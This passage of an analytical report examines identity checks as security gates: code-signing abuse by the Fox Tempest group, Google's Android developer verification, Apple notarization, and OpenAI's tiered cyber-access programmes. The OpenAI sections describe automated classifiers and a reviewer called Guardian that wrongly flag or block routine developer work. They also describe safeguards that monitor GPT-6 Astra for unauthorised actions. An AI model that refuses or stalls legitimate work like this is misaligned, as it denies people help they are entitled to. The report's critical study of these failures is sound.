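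Seven months later, Microsoft's *ADV230001* (2023) made almost the same announcement, with more malicious drivers and more suspended accounts. In January 2024 a researcher found another suspicious file with a Microsoft hardware signature. In *Signed, sealed, but not always secure*, St. Myers and Cutler traced its submission to the company Hainan YouHu Technology. Klopsch, a researcher at the security company Sophos, found that Poortry's makers kept developing it after Microsoft closed the loophole they had used to get it signed.

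Suspending accounts one at a time stopped the people Microsoft had caught, but others could still enrol. The identity check that led to the 2026 suspensions was broader, but it doesn't affect drivers that Microsoft has already approved. Check Point Research's *Large-Scale Exploitation of Legacy Driver* describes attackers who took an old, legitimately signed driver with a known flaw and made more than 2,500 variants without breaking its signature, so they never had to identify themselves to anyone.

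### Hardware keys, shorter certificates and cloud signing

The industry responded to theft by making keys harder to copy. Since 1 June 2023, publishers have had to keep the keys for new ordinary certificates in secure hardware, such as a special USB device, according to *New Issuance Requirements for OV Code Signing Certificates* (Catherine, 2023), a guide on a certificate reseller's site. An intruder can't copy a key out of the device, but one who controls the publisher's computer may still be able to sign with it.

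Storing certificates on hardware does little to stop a seller who obtained them under a false name. Extended validation certificates already came on USB devices in 2017, and the sellers that Kozák and colleagues observed mailed the devices. Certificates also continue to be stolen. Daily Security Review's *ESET Finds WIN_DRV* (2026) reports that the security company ESET found malware signed with a stolen extended validation certificate on government networks in four countries.

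The maximum lifetime of a certificate also fell from 39 months to 460 days on 1 March 2026, under the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025), which Microsoft proposed. Seven authorities voted for it, two abstained and none voted against. A thief now has less time to use a stolen key before its certificate expires. But the change barely affects people who buy certificates for malware, because they already preferred short ones. In Zhao and colleagues' data, 84% of the certificates that attackers had obtained under false identities lasted about a year, compared with 29% of those on honest software, so honest publishers will do most of the extra renewing.

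Microsoft's cloud signing service, Artifact Signing (formerly Trusted Signing), checks a publisher's identity once and then issues certificates that last only 72 hours. Zhao and colleagues found few of these certificates in malware collected up to 2024, and suggested that the service had been highly effective in preventing abuse. By May 2025, criminals were selling access to it.

### Fox Tempest, 2025–2026

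Fox Tempest is Microsoft's name for a group that signed other criminals' malware for a fee. According to Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026), the group had operated since at least May 2025 and created more than a thousand certificates through Artifact Signing. Customers uploaded a malicious file and got it back with a valid signature. Kozák and colleagues looked for such services in 2017 and found only people selling certificates.

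One customer, a ransomware group that Microsoft calls Vanilla Tempest, used the service to sign fake Microsoft Teams installers with a certificate from Microsoft itself. The group bought advertisements that appeared when people searched for Teams and led them to a fake download page. The installers gave the group remote access to victims' computers, and in some cases it then deployed ransomware.

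Fox Tempest passed Artifact Signing's identity check hundreds of times. Microsoft thinks the group very likely used stolen identities of people or firms in the United States and Canada. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026), which announced a court case against the group, describes hundreds of fraudulent accounts built on invented identities and the names of legitimate organisations.

Microsoft had been tracking Fox Tempest since September 2025, closing accounts and revoking certificates as it found them. In February 2026 the group moved its customers to rented virtual machines. In May Microsoft seized the group's website, took hundreds of the machines offline and reported that it had revoked more than a thousand certificates. Each certificate lasted only three days, but revocation was still necessary because a timestamped signature stays valid after its certificate expires. Criminals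 complained of trouble using the service, and Fox Tempest tried to move them to a different company's signing service.

### The price of a signature as a measure of the gate

An identity check that attackers can pay to get around still stops those who can't afford to. A criminal will buy a signature only if he expects it to bring in more than it costs, so the black-market price gives a rough idea of which attackers the check deters.

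| What the buyer got | Period | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary certificate from a black-market seller | 2015 | $1,000 |
| Ordinary certificate from a black-market seller | 2017 | $350–500 |
| The same, with a SmartScreen reputation | 2017 | $800 |
| Extended validation certificate from a black-market seller | 2016–2017 | $1,600–3,000 |
| Signing through Fox Tempest | 2025–2026 | $5,000–9,000 |

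The first four rows come from Kozák and colleagues and the last from Microsoft. DigiCert charged honest customers $539 for a one-year ordinary certificate, according to Zhao and colleagues. The years and issuers differ, but a black-market buyer in 2017 paid slightly less than that for an ordinary certificate in somebody else's name. Stricter checks made extended-validation certificates several times as expensive, and two of the four sellers didn't offer them.

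Fox Tempest's prices were higher again. Stricter checks may have made signatures harder to obtain, as Microsoft hopes its action will, or the customers may have become richer, since ransomware groups can earn millions from their attacks. The prices are also not quite comparable, because the 2017 buyers got a certificate to keep and Fox Tempest's customers paid for a service. The higher prices had not shrunk the trade, since Microsoft estimates the group's proceeds in the millions of dollars, whereas Codesigning Guru had taken in less than $5,000 a month.

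There is better evidence that the checks keep most malware from getting a valid signature. Of the 1.33 million signed pieces of malware that Zhao and colleagues examined, 1.09 million had signatures that Windows rejects, often copied from other software. About 228,000 had a signature from a recognised authority. Many attackers apparently found a real certificate too expensive or too much trouble. These are counts of files, though, and one attacker can produce thousands of them.

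The checks also created the demand for certificates, because Windows warns about unsigned programs and some antivirus products examine signed ones less closely. Kozák and colleagues found sellers advertising their certificates as a way around SmartScreen, and one charged twice as much for a certificate that already had a good reputation. When a criminal gets a valid signature, Windows presents the malware as the work of a verified publisher, so a victim has more reason to trust it than if nobody had checked publishers.

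Defenders can take that advantage back by revoking certificates, and they don't need to know the publisher's true name to do so. Microsoft could revoke Fox Tempest's certificates although the names on them were false. The identity check adds the work of finding a new name each time, but the repeated approvals at Sectigo and Microsoft suggest that this often took little effort. The CA/Browser Forum's rules also let authorities give extra scrutiny to names on revoked certificates, so an innocent company whose identity criminals have used could have more trouble getting its own certificate.

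The checks seem to have deterred attackers with little money more than those with a lot. They probably discouraged people who spread malware for small sums, but ransomware groups, which attack hospitals and schools, could pay several thousand dollars for a signature and still make a profit.

### What honest small projects pay

For an unpaid developer, $539 a year may be more than a project earns. DigiCert charges $1,024 for two years and $1,536 for three, so buying several years at once never saved much, and the 460-day limit now prevents a single certificate from lasting that long. Someone who writes a driver needs a registered business and the more expensive extended validation certificate.

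Buying a certificate doesn't necessarily remove the warnings, because SmartScreen can still warn about a program with a valid signature if the certificate is new to it. Codesigning Guru told its customers that they would need 2,000 to 3,000 installations of harmless software to avoid this. A popular program can reach that number in a day, but the honest author of a specialised one might have to wait years. In 2017, a criminal could avoid the wait by paying an extra $400 for a certificate that already had a reputation.

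Developers of ordinary applications have cheaper options. The SignPath Foundation signs qualifying open-source projects for free, using a certificate in its own name. Certum, a Polish authority, sells a discounted certificate to individual open-source developers. Microsoft introduced its cloud signing service at $9.99 a month, or about $120 a year, which is less than a quarter of DigiCert's price. But in 2025 the service accepted individual developers only from the United States and Canada. This excluded honest developers in countries such as Brazil, though Fox Tempest probably gained access with stolen American and Canadian identities.

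Sigstore, a free open-source system, avoids the paperwork. A developer logs in with an existing online account and receives a certificate that lasts a few minutes, which Sigstore records in a public log. Anyone can then check that the same account signed each release, without knowing the developer's legal name. Zhao and colleagues recommend that certificate authorities keep similar logs to help honest publishers notice certificates issued in their names. Windows doesn't recognise Sigstore's certificates as proof of a verified publisher, so a project that relies on Sigstore alone still looks unsigned to most of its Windows users.

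## Android developer verification: identity checks for apps outside the store

In August 2025 Google announced identity checks for nearly everyone who writes Android apps, including developers who have never used its store. Android has always let people install apps from a website, a rival store or a friend, which is called sideloading. Under the new rule, an app installs normally on a certified device (broadly, one sold with Google's own apps and services) only if a verified developer has registered it. The plan covers far more people than Microsoft's driver rule, but unverified developers still have some ways to reach users, which the locked-out driver developers didn't have.

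### What a developer must submit

Google requires Android developers to provide a legal name, address, email address and phone number, according to its *Elevating Android security to keep it open and safe*. Individuals must also provide a government ID and pay a one-time fee of $25. Organisations must prove that they control their website and provide a D-U-N-S number, a free business identifier from Dun & Bradstreet that can take 28 days to arrive. According to The Stack, they must also name a person responsible for their apps and supply company registration papers and at least one government ID.

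The developer then registers each app. Every Android app has a package name, such as org.example.notes, and its developer signs each release with a private key. Android developers generate these keys themselves, without a certificate authority, and a phone uses the signature to check that an update comes from whoever signed the installed version. Google's *Register on Android Developer Console* tells developers to enter the package name and a fingerprint of the key. If the name is already in use, they also sign a file to prove that they hold the key, without sharing the key itself. Anyone who has lost the key can't register the app under its old name.

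Google checks the developer's identity but does not examine the app. Frey (2025), in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, compares this to an ID check at an airport, which is separate from the screening of bags.

Some devices are exempt. Employers can install unregistered apps on phones they manage, and Google won't run the checks in countries under sanctions. Phones without Google's services are also unaffected, such as those running LineageOS, a free version of Android that volunteers maintain.

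### Enforcement so far

Google first planned to apply the rule to every app in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand from September 2026. Frey says it chose countries where fraudulent apps were a particular problem. In June 2026, Google narrowed the first phase to seven app stores: Google Play and those of Samsung, Honor, Oppo, Xiaomi, vivo and Transsion (Forsythe, 2026, *Android developer verification*). This phase began on 30 September. The checks extend to the rest of the world from January 2027, starting with the same seven companies. Simons (2026), in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, quotes Google as saying the checks will reach all installation sources "over several months".

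As of early December 2026, Google was enforcing the rule mainly where it changed the least for developers. Google Play had required developers to verify since 2023, and Google registered over 99% of Play apps automatically. Stores outside the seven were exempt from the first phase, so its results provide little evidence about sideloaded malware or developers who refuse to register.

Google says registered apps account for over 99% of Android installs worldwide. In *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, Pogorelec (2026) calls the remaining 1% a small number "unless the app is yours". That 1% of installs could also be spread across many apps. If one app had a million installs and 999 others had ten each, registering the popular one would cover 99% of installs but only 0.1% of apps. Google's figure suggests that most users will notice little, but we can infer almost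 nothing from it about how many developers remain unregistered.

### Google's case and its malware figure

Google's main argument for verification is that it would hinder repeat offenders. When Google takes down a malicious app, the people behind it can release another under a new name the same day. With verification, they would also need a new identity. Banks and governments in the first four countries, including Brazil's banking federation and ministries in Indonesia and Thailand, welcomed the requirement.

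Frey supports the case with an internal analysis that found "over 50 times more malware" from sideloaded internet sources than on Google Play. She doesn't explain how Google obtained the number, which could count malicious apps, installations or infected phones, either as a total or as a rate. The comparison also groups all internet sources together, from links texted by fraudsters to downloads from careful open-source projects.

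Even a well-documented ratio would show only that sideloading is riskier than Google Play. Estimating what identity checks would prevent requires knowing how much sideloaded malware comes from people Google has already caught, and how many of them could not get another identity. Frey says Google has seen "firsthand" how verification helped on Play after 2023, but gives no figures from before and after. Google also reviews apps on Play, so any improvement would be hard to credit to the identity check alone.

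Fox Tempest got past Microsoft's check, which is a reason to expect Google's to have a modest effect. A fraudster who passes Google's check can register a fake banking app under a new package name, and Google won't notice the bank's logo because it doesn't look at the app's contents. Still, as with code signing, the check should discourage people who make little from each app.

### What F-Droid and its allies object to

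F-Droid is a store for free, open-source Android apps. Its volunteers review an app's public source code, compile it and usually sign the result with F-Droid's own key. If a build is reproducible (anyone who compiles the code gets an identical file), F-Droid can distribute it with the author's signature instead. In September 2025, F-Droid said Google's rule would end the project as it existed.

F-Droid can't make the developers of its apps register. Many are volunteers, some work under pseudonyms, and someone who publishes a privacy tool may have good reasons not to give a passport to a large American company. Because F-Droid works from public code, it may have no contact with a developer.

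F-Droid refuses to register the apps itself because claiming a package name would in effect seize exclusive distribution rights to someone else's work. It's FOSS's *Google Says Developer Verification Makes Android Safer* reports that IzzyOnDroid, which distributes apps signed by their authors, faces the same outcome as F-Droid.

Package names cause problems even for authors who are willing to register. The same app may be on Google Play with one signature and on F-Droid with another. The Stack reports that a developer with more than half of an app's known installs automatically owns its name, and others have to ask to use it too. For many apps, that will presumably favour the Play version. Google's *Frequently asked questions* says a developer can attach several keys to one name, or apply to share a name after an additional review. Google has also published a guide for apps in open-source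 stores. These measures could resolve the conflict between signatures if the author is prepared to register, but they don't help if the author has disappeared or wants to stay anonymous.

The broadest objection is that the rule gives Google control over apps distributed outside its own store. A developer whom Google Play rejects today can use another store or a website. Once the rule covers every source, a developer whom Google refuses to verify will lose the normal way to reach users through any of them. EFF, a digital-rights group, warns that registration could help Google preserve its app-store monopoly just as a court has ordered it to stop punishing developers who use competitors. In February 2026, EFF, F-Droid, the Tor Project and dozens of other organisations asked Google to withdraw the plan. TechRadar's *Proton, Tor, AdGuard among 40+ asking Google* quotes their complaint that Google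 was extending its control into channels where it has "no legitimate operational role".

F-Droid also considers the check unnecessary, because Play Protect, Google's malware scanner, already disables known malicious apps wherever they came from. Google replies that scanners catch many threats but that new anonymous apps quickly replace the malicious apps it removes. Both claims are plausible, and Google hasn't published data showing how much malware gets past the scanner. In *LineageOS and Android’s upcoming developer verification*, Holwerda (2026) quotes Nolen Johnson of LineageOS, who writes that fraud can be a real problem and that restricting developers can be "a convenient side effect" of solving it this way. Johnson declines to guess at Google's reasoning.

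F-Droid has not closed. *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown* (Mehta, 2026) describes a completely rewritten app that F-Droid announced in September. But Google's checks did not yet apply to F-Droid then, so its survival doesn't yet refute the warning.

### The concessions: small accounts and a slower route

Google gave ground in November 2025, after a campaign against the plan, and put both of its concessions into effect in August 2026.

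Students and hobbyists can open a limited distribution account, which requires no government ID and no fee. People install the app by accepting an invitation from the developer. Google originally capped these accounts at 20 devices and later raised the limit to 50. That is enough for a class project or a family's shopping-list app, but not for a public release. A developer whose app becomes popular can convert to a full account by completing the identity check.

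The other concession, which Google calls the "advanced flow", lets users install apps from unverified developers after a one-time set-up. Google explained the steps in March 2026, and nearly all of them are meant to interrupt scams in which a caller frightens someone into installing malware and stays on the line to talk them past the warnings.

1. The user turns on developer mode in the phone's settings, so nobody can switch off the protection with a single tap on a warning.
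2. The user confirms that no one is coaching them.
3. The user restarts the phone and unlocks it again. This ends any call and any remote-control session.
4. The user waits 24 hours, then confirms the change with a fingerprint, face or PIN.
5. The user allows unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. A warning still appears when they install one, but they can tap "Install Anyway".

The setting carries over to a new phone with the user's account. Users can turn developer mode off afterwards, so they can still use the banking apps that won't run with it on. People with a computer can skip the wait by installing apps from it with Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a tool for developers.

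| Route | ID and fee for the developer | Who can install the app | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full account | Government ID and $25 | Anyone | Nothing new |
| Limited distribution account | Neither | Up to 50 devices | Accept an invitation |
| Advanced flow | Neither | Anyone who has completed the set-up | Restart, wait a day and confirm, once |
| ADB | Neither | Anyone with a computer and the tool | Install from the computer |

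A cautious user who chooses the seven-day option may not expect to lose security fixes when the permission lapses. Unregistered apps can be updated only while the advanced flow is on, or through ADB, so an app installed during the seven days will stay on the device but stop receiving fixes. The same will happen to people who already have an app whose developer doesn't register, once the rule covers the place they got it from. WireGuard's users were in a similar position during Microsoft's suspension, but Android users can restore updates themselves without waiting for the developer's account to be reinstated.

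### Does the slower route stop scammers without stopping developers?

The design makes sense against scams that depend on panic, because the caller loses contact at the restart and has to persuade the victim again a day later, after the victim has had time to ring their bank or a relative. It should work much less well against investment and romance frauds, where the criminal may spend weeks gaining someone's trust and can easily wait one more day.

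A criminal can also avoid the wait by registering under a false or borrowed identity, after which the app installs normally. Limited accounts, which require no ID, may offer another way in. A fraudster who takes $2,000 from each victim could make $100,000 from 50 devices, although the invitations would slow the work and Google could close the account once it noticed. After a user chooses "indefinitely", only the ordinary warning protects them.

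The route for installing unregistered apps gives honest developers a real fallback, somewhat as weaker models do for unverified users of AI. It suits F-Droid's regular users fairly well, since they can go through the steps once and then install as many unregistered apps as they like. It is much less useful to a pseudonymous developer with a general audience. Someone who needs a secure messaging app today will have to wait until tomorrow, and may well choose a registered one instead. The developer can publish freely but will probably lose many first-time users, who have the least reason to put up with the delay.

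Keep Android Open, the campaign against the plan, calls the route for installing unregistered apps a "deterrence mechanism" that almost nobody will complete. It also says that Google will block every unregistered app with "no opt-out", which is wrong now that the route exists. Android Authority's *Google begins rolling out Android’s controversial new sideloading flow* (2026) gives the route's arrival date as 18 August. The campaign's stronger point is that the route runs through Google's own services and not the operating system, so Google could lengthen the wait or remove the option without anyone's consent.

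Google hasn't released figures on how many people give up partway or how many scams the delay has prevented. Keverenge (2026), in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, cites a poll in which 82% of respondents called the approach overkill or said it made Android less open. The respondents were readers of a site for Android enthusiasts, so the poll measures annoyance among the people most able to complete the steps. In 2027, Google could run a better test by comparing malware infections and abandoned set-ups in countries that get the full rule early with those in countries that get it later.

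### Apple's notarization

Apple has run a similar check on Mac software since 2019. A developer who distributes software outside Apple's store joins its developer programme for $99 a year, signs the software with a certificate from Apple and uploads it for an automated malware scan. If the scan finds nothing, Apple notarizes the software, and Macs open it normally. Malware has passed both the developer check and the scan. In August 2020 Peter Dantini found a fake website for Homebrew, a popular Mac tool, distributing adware that Apple had notarized. Security researcher Patrick Wardle identified it as Shlayer, a common family of Mac malware. Apple revoked the certificates, but within days the site was distributing new copies that Apple had also notarized.

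That same month Apple mistakenly closed the developer account of Charlie Monroe, who sells a video downloader called Downie, and revoked his certificate. His customers could not open programs they had already bought and installed on their Macs, whereas users of Microsoft's suspended driver developers still had a working old version. Apple restored the account within about a day and apologised, explaining that an automated process had wrongly flagged it as malicious.

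## OpenAI: organisation checks and Trusted Access for Cyber

Unlike Google and Apple, which check people who publish software, OpenAI checks people who use its models. It has two identity checks for developers and security workers. Verified Organization, which began in April 2025, gives developers access to certain models and features. Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC), which began in February 2026, makes the models refuse fewer requests from security workers. In both cases, Persona examines the applicant's ID, and OpenAI then decides whether to grant access.

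### Verified Organization

Developers pay to use OpenAI's models through an API. OpenAI attaches the payments and permissions to an "organisation", which can be a large company or one person working alone. Singh (2025), in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*, reported that under the original rules, verifying an organisation required a government ID, one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, and some organisations would not qualify. Those that didn't qualify could keep using the models they already had, and OpenAI said it might later open the restricted models to everybody.

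OpenAI said it introduced the checks because a small minority of developers broke its usage policies. Singh suggests it may also have wanted to protect its intellectual property, since it had been investigating whether a group linked to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had taken large amounts of data through the API to train models.

That second motive fits some of the restricted features better. *FAQ*, a user-written guide on OpenAI's developer forum, lists several restricted models, including the reasoning model o3, the image generator gpt-image-1 and, for new accounts, GPT-5. It also lists summaries of a model's reasoning, which are of little use to a fraudster but valuable to a competitor who wants to train a model on them. Streaming, which displays an answer as the model generates it, was also restricted. In *O3 model fails to work and requires verification*, Denis_Pronto describes an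 automation tool that could not stream o3 without verification, although the same account key worked with o3 elsewhere.

Customers who spent a lot could avoid some of these checks. OpenAI sorts organisations into five tiers, mostly by how much they have paid. It opened o3 to most organisations in the top two tiers and required the others to verify, according to help text quoted in *03 api access generates a 404 (Not Found) error*. High spending did not exempt organisations from verification for gpt-image-1. A developer in the top tier posted the error message they received in the forum thread *Gpt-images-1 403*.

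### Refusals after a successful ID check

In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, Mike L (2025) says Persona confirmed his ID on 8 August 2025. When he returned to OpenAI's site, OpenAI refused him access without giving a reason or letting him try again. He was a long-standing customer in the highest tier, and he wrote that his projects had stopped and he was having to switch to competitors.

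In another forum thread, *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, OpenAI's support account had described how this can happen. An organisation gets the message "unable to verify" if it trips an "integrity flag", even when the ID is valid. The support account didn't say what sets off the flag, but it did say that OpenAI considers an account's age and the quality of its billing signals when it admits big spenders without an ID check. OpenAI could make exceptions by hand in rare cases, but customers had no way to retry.

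Mike L argued that Persona's confirmation proved he was legitimate. It proved his identity, while OpenAI was apparently deciding whether to trust his organisation, and NIST treats the two as separate questions. But a customer who reads "unable to verify" will naturally assume that something is wrong with the photograph or document. One person in the thread where OpenAI gave its explanation had repeated the check ten times.

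The 90-day rule also blocked people who needed to verify more than one account with the same ID. In *Organization Verification failed after identity verification*, a developer who had earlier verified a client's organisation could not verify their own. Another had used their national ID for a personal account and then needed it for a business. Many companies keep separate accounts for development, testing and the live product, and a participant worked out that such a company would need IDs from three people.

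OpenAI's support account advised having another owner verify the organisation. One customer invited his wife as an administrator, and she passed with her own ID. This lets honest customers back in, but it weakens the accountability an identity check is supposed to provide, because the person OpenAI identified may never use the models.

Some problems had nothing to do with either rule. One person's phone camera was broken, and the verification link expired before they could finish. A company that had used gpt-image-1 for months had to verify again and failed. Another customer said he had repeatedly sent incorporation papers and several IDs. He said he had also been sharing his company's data with OpenAI in return for free use of models he could not access. OpenAI support eventually looked up his organisation and found it had been approved on 11 August.

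These threads are good evidence of how the check fails but not of how often it does, since people who pass have little reason to post. The user who wrote the forum guide warns of a "high chance" of failure but gives no numbers.

OpenAI's current rules, in its *API Organization Verification*, are stricter about reusing an ID. They allow each person to verify only one account or organisation, with no mention of 90 days, and attempting more may lead to blocked access. OpenAI won't manually override a result or explain a decision further. Some applicants can retry or appeal, and OpenAI tells them so in the refusal notice. People who fail keep the access they already had, unlike Microsoft's suspended driver developers, who lost theirs.

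### Who can join Trusted Access for Cyber

TAC began alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that could work by itself for hours or days. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a dual-use request. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and added automated monitoring for suspicious ones. It warned that while it adjusted these safeguards, they might affect legitimate developers. TAC was meant to reduce these effects for people who identified themselves.

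Individuals apply through a page on ChatGPT's website. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government ID, KYC checks and other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device. Organisations apply separately and may have to describe their security work, their intended use of the model and the OpenAI workspace they will use.

OpenAI then weighs the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion presumably helps a large security vendor more than a technician at a small hospital. It also fits poorly with OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), which promises clear, objective criteria and says it would be inappropriate for the company to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

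Members may work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. A security consultant can therefore examine a client's network with consent, but can't give the client access to the model. In June 2026, OpenAI made an exception for security vendors. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes a partner programme that lets them use GPT-5.5 with TAC in products they provide to customers.

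Approval for TAC did not include access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models. The first, GPT-5.4-Cyber, came out in April 2026 for vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It refused fewer security requests and could analyse compiled software without the source code, which helps defenders study malware. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May, initially for people protecting critical infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company trained it mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cybersecurity test. Someone refused access to it therefore lost help with requests that GPT-5.5 would refuse, more than any extra capability.

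### The same request at different levels

OpenAI's May announcement illustrates the levels with an already public flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. In the example, a user asks for an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, along with instructions. A defender might want an exploit to confirm that a repair works.

A user with an ordinary account may get a warning that the chat has been flagged for possible cybersecurity risk and an invitation to apply for TAC. GPT-5.5 may instead decline to write the exploit and offer something safer, such as a scanner that finds vulnerable versions. With TAC, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

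The user next asks the model to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 with TAC declines and suggests ways to check systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack and uses it to run a command on a local test server.

Each request is worded the same at every level, so OpenAI can't be using the wording to judge whether the work is legitimate. In the second request, the user doesn't claim to own the website. OpenAI relies on what it learned when it approved the account, on monitoring, and on the user's promise to follow the rules. Wrongly approving an attacker therefore does more harm at the highest level, where the attacker would get help with a live target as well as with the code.

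### Flagged requests and the weaker model

Most developers never apply for TAC, and OpenAI judges their requests by content, using a classifier (a program that estimates risk) to look for signs of hacking. According to *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, a blog post about OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Codex may send a request that shows such signs to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker hacking skills. For requests that look more dangerous, Codex hides the answer and warns that it has flagged the account.

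Moving a user to an older, weaker model does less damage than a ban, and many tasks don't need the best model. But the quality of the work can drop halfway through a project. A developer who is refused outright knows to look for help elsewhere, whereas the older model may produce a plausible fix that misses part of the problem.

The blog post collects complaints that developers filed on Codex's public issue tracker between April and July 2026. Codex flagged one person's account during ordinary programming and internal documentation, and blocked another person's routine system administration. A developer doing government and mobile-network work supplied screenshots. The flags also stopped one paying customer from completing the TAC verification that was supposed to reduce them.

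The post attributes many of these errors to vocabulary. Words such as "token", "payload" and "exfiltration" appear in descriptions of both attacks and ordinary work on login systems. It also suggests that signs of misuse add up over a conversation, so a harmless command late in a long session may set off the classifier. This would explain why defenders complained so much, but the theory is based on their reports, not on a test of the classifier. About ten complaints also can't show what share of flags were wrong.

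A separate fault in July is easier to trace. Codex has a reviewer called Guardian, which judges the agent's proposed actions. On 9 July, OpenAI released a version with new instructions for Guardian. According to the blog post, Guardian then misclassified routine uploads of code to developers' own private storage as data theft. OpenAI restored the old instructions four days later, and its release notes attribute the change to a "prompting regression". The developers hadn't changed their behaviour, and proving their identity again would not have helped.

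Approved TAC members may still get refusals or a message that their request has gone to a fallback model, according to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting OpenAI Daybreak*. The post's description of TAC as removing the automatic switch to a weaker model is therefore too strong. Members can report a clearly defensive request that OpenAI has blocked.

### Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI reorganised TAC in August 2026 under the name Daybreak, with two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced the tiers together with GPT-5.6-Cyber. By then, many defenders were getting high refusal rates from several companies' frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

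Daybreak Blue reduces general-purpose models' refusals of defensive work. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* gives examples of this work, including finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red adds specialised models for tasks such as testing whether an exploit works. Red requires separate approval, which OpenAI's help page describes only for organisations. The table shows the arrangement after the release of the GPT-6 models.

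| Access | Who can get it | Models with reduced refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations with separate approval | Also GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations approved for this model | Also GPT-6 Cyber |

Approved customers still have to switch the access on. In an API account, an owner must enable it for a project other than the default one, and each request must specify the right tier. A customer who omits the setting gets the ordinary safeguards. Some people who appear to have been refused may therefore have a configuration problem that they can fix themselves.

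### The limits on GPT-6 Astra

Astra was the first model that OpenAI classed as a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's Amelia Glaese said the model can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step" (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). During testing, it discovered two such flaws and combined them. OpenAI delayed the release to add safeguards and limited the strongest cybersecurity features to a small group of testers.

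Daybreak Blue members get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and Luna, but Astra has the same safeguards for them as for everyone else. OpenAI says it is working on reducing Astra's refusals for Blue members. Until then, an independent researcher who has passed every individual check can't get the access a Red organisation gets. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would prevent some legitimate defensive work.

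OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards might stop tasks that have nothing to do with security. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the flagged action, but a task running through the API stops. The safeguards also monitor the model for unauthorised actions, a risk that checking the user's identity cannot reduce.

### Hardware keys as a condition of access

Once OpenAI gives some accounts more freedom than others, those accounts become worth stealing. An attacker who can't pass the ID check could trick a verified researcher into entering a password on a fake login page. OpenAI responded by adding login requirements to Trusted Access for Cyber.

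In May, OpenAI announced that individuals using its most permissive models would need Advanced Account Security, a stricter login setting, from 1 June. In July, Biometric Update reported that individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber would also need a passkey stored on a physical device by 1 September. OpenAI later gave existing members until 1 October, according to its help page. Members who missed the deadline would keep ChatGPT but return to standard access.

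The device must meet a security standard called FIDO2 and be able to prove its model to OpenAI. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count, and OpenAI excludes two models of key by name. The requirement helps against phishing, because a fake website can't collect the secret. But as with code-signing keys, the hardware doesn't stop someone who enrolled under a false identity.

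The rule caused trouble for people who had joined through work. Advanced Account Security isn't available on accounts that a company manages centrally or that are tied to an internet domain the company has claimed. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a member since mid-April describes being unable to turn it on for a work account. OpenAI's support suggested a personal account instead. The member opened one and completed Persona's check, but OpenAI replied that it couldn't verify their identity or that the account was ineligible.

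The member's ID may have been the problem, because OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, and the member may already have used the ID to verify the work account. OpenAI didn't confirm this, but if it's correct, OpenAI's staff had recommended a step that its rules prevented.

A member with no working login method can start recovery with a saved recovery key, but must then wait 48 hours. Someone who loses every login method and every recovery key may lose the account permanently. A member who turns off the security setting can lose TAC and must repeat the identity check, with no guarantee of approval.

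### Access that OpenAI removed by mistake

OpenAI says it corrected a technical problem in its verification process and removed the affected individual accounts' access to Daybreak Blue, which opened in August. "This was our error, and we're sorry for the disruption," the company says on its help page. It doesn't explain the problem or say how many people it affected. OpenAI may have approved these accounts without a complete check and withdrawn access when it noticed.

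OpenAI apologised but did not restore access. Members had to reapply under its current requirements, which might have become stricter since they first qualified. A researcher who had done nothing wrong could therefore lose access permanently.

Another case in the thread about failed verification shows why a ban on overriding results can make faults harder to find. A subscriber saved the messages sent between their browser and OpenAI during the check. These showed that the account was eligible beforehand and that OpenAI recorded the verification as "failed" afterwards. The subscriber accepted that an eligible account could still fail, and asked only whether OpenAI had recorded Persona's result correctly.

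Several support agents said they could not override the result, explain it, or offer a retry or an appeal. None said whether anyone had compared the two records. OpenAI's rule makes some sense because impostors might talk an agent into approving them, but an agent could check for a recording error without approving anyone.

OpenAI also excludes people by location and age. It says Daybreak is unavailable in some regions and that it may add more, but the help page doesn't list them. It refuses applicants whose ID shows they are under 18. People excluded for these reasons haven't necessarily failed an identity check, and a clearer photo of their passport won't get them access.

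### The television researcher's ban

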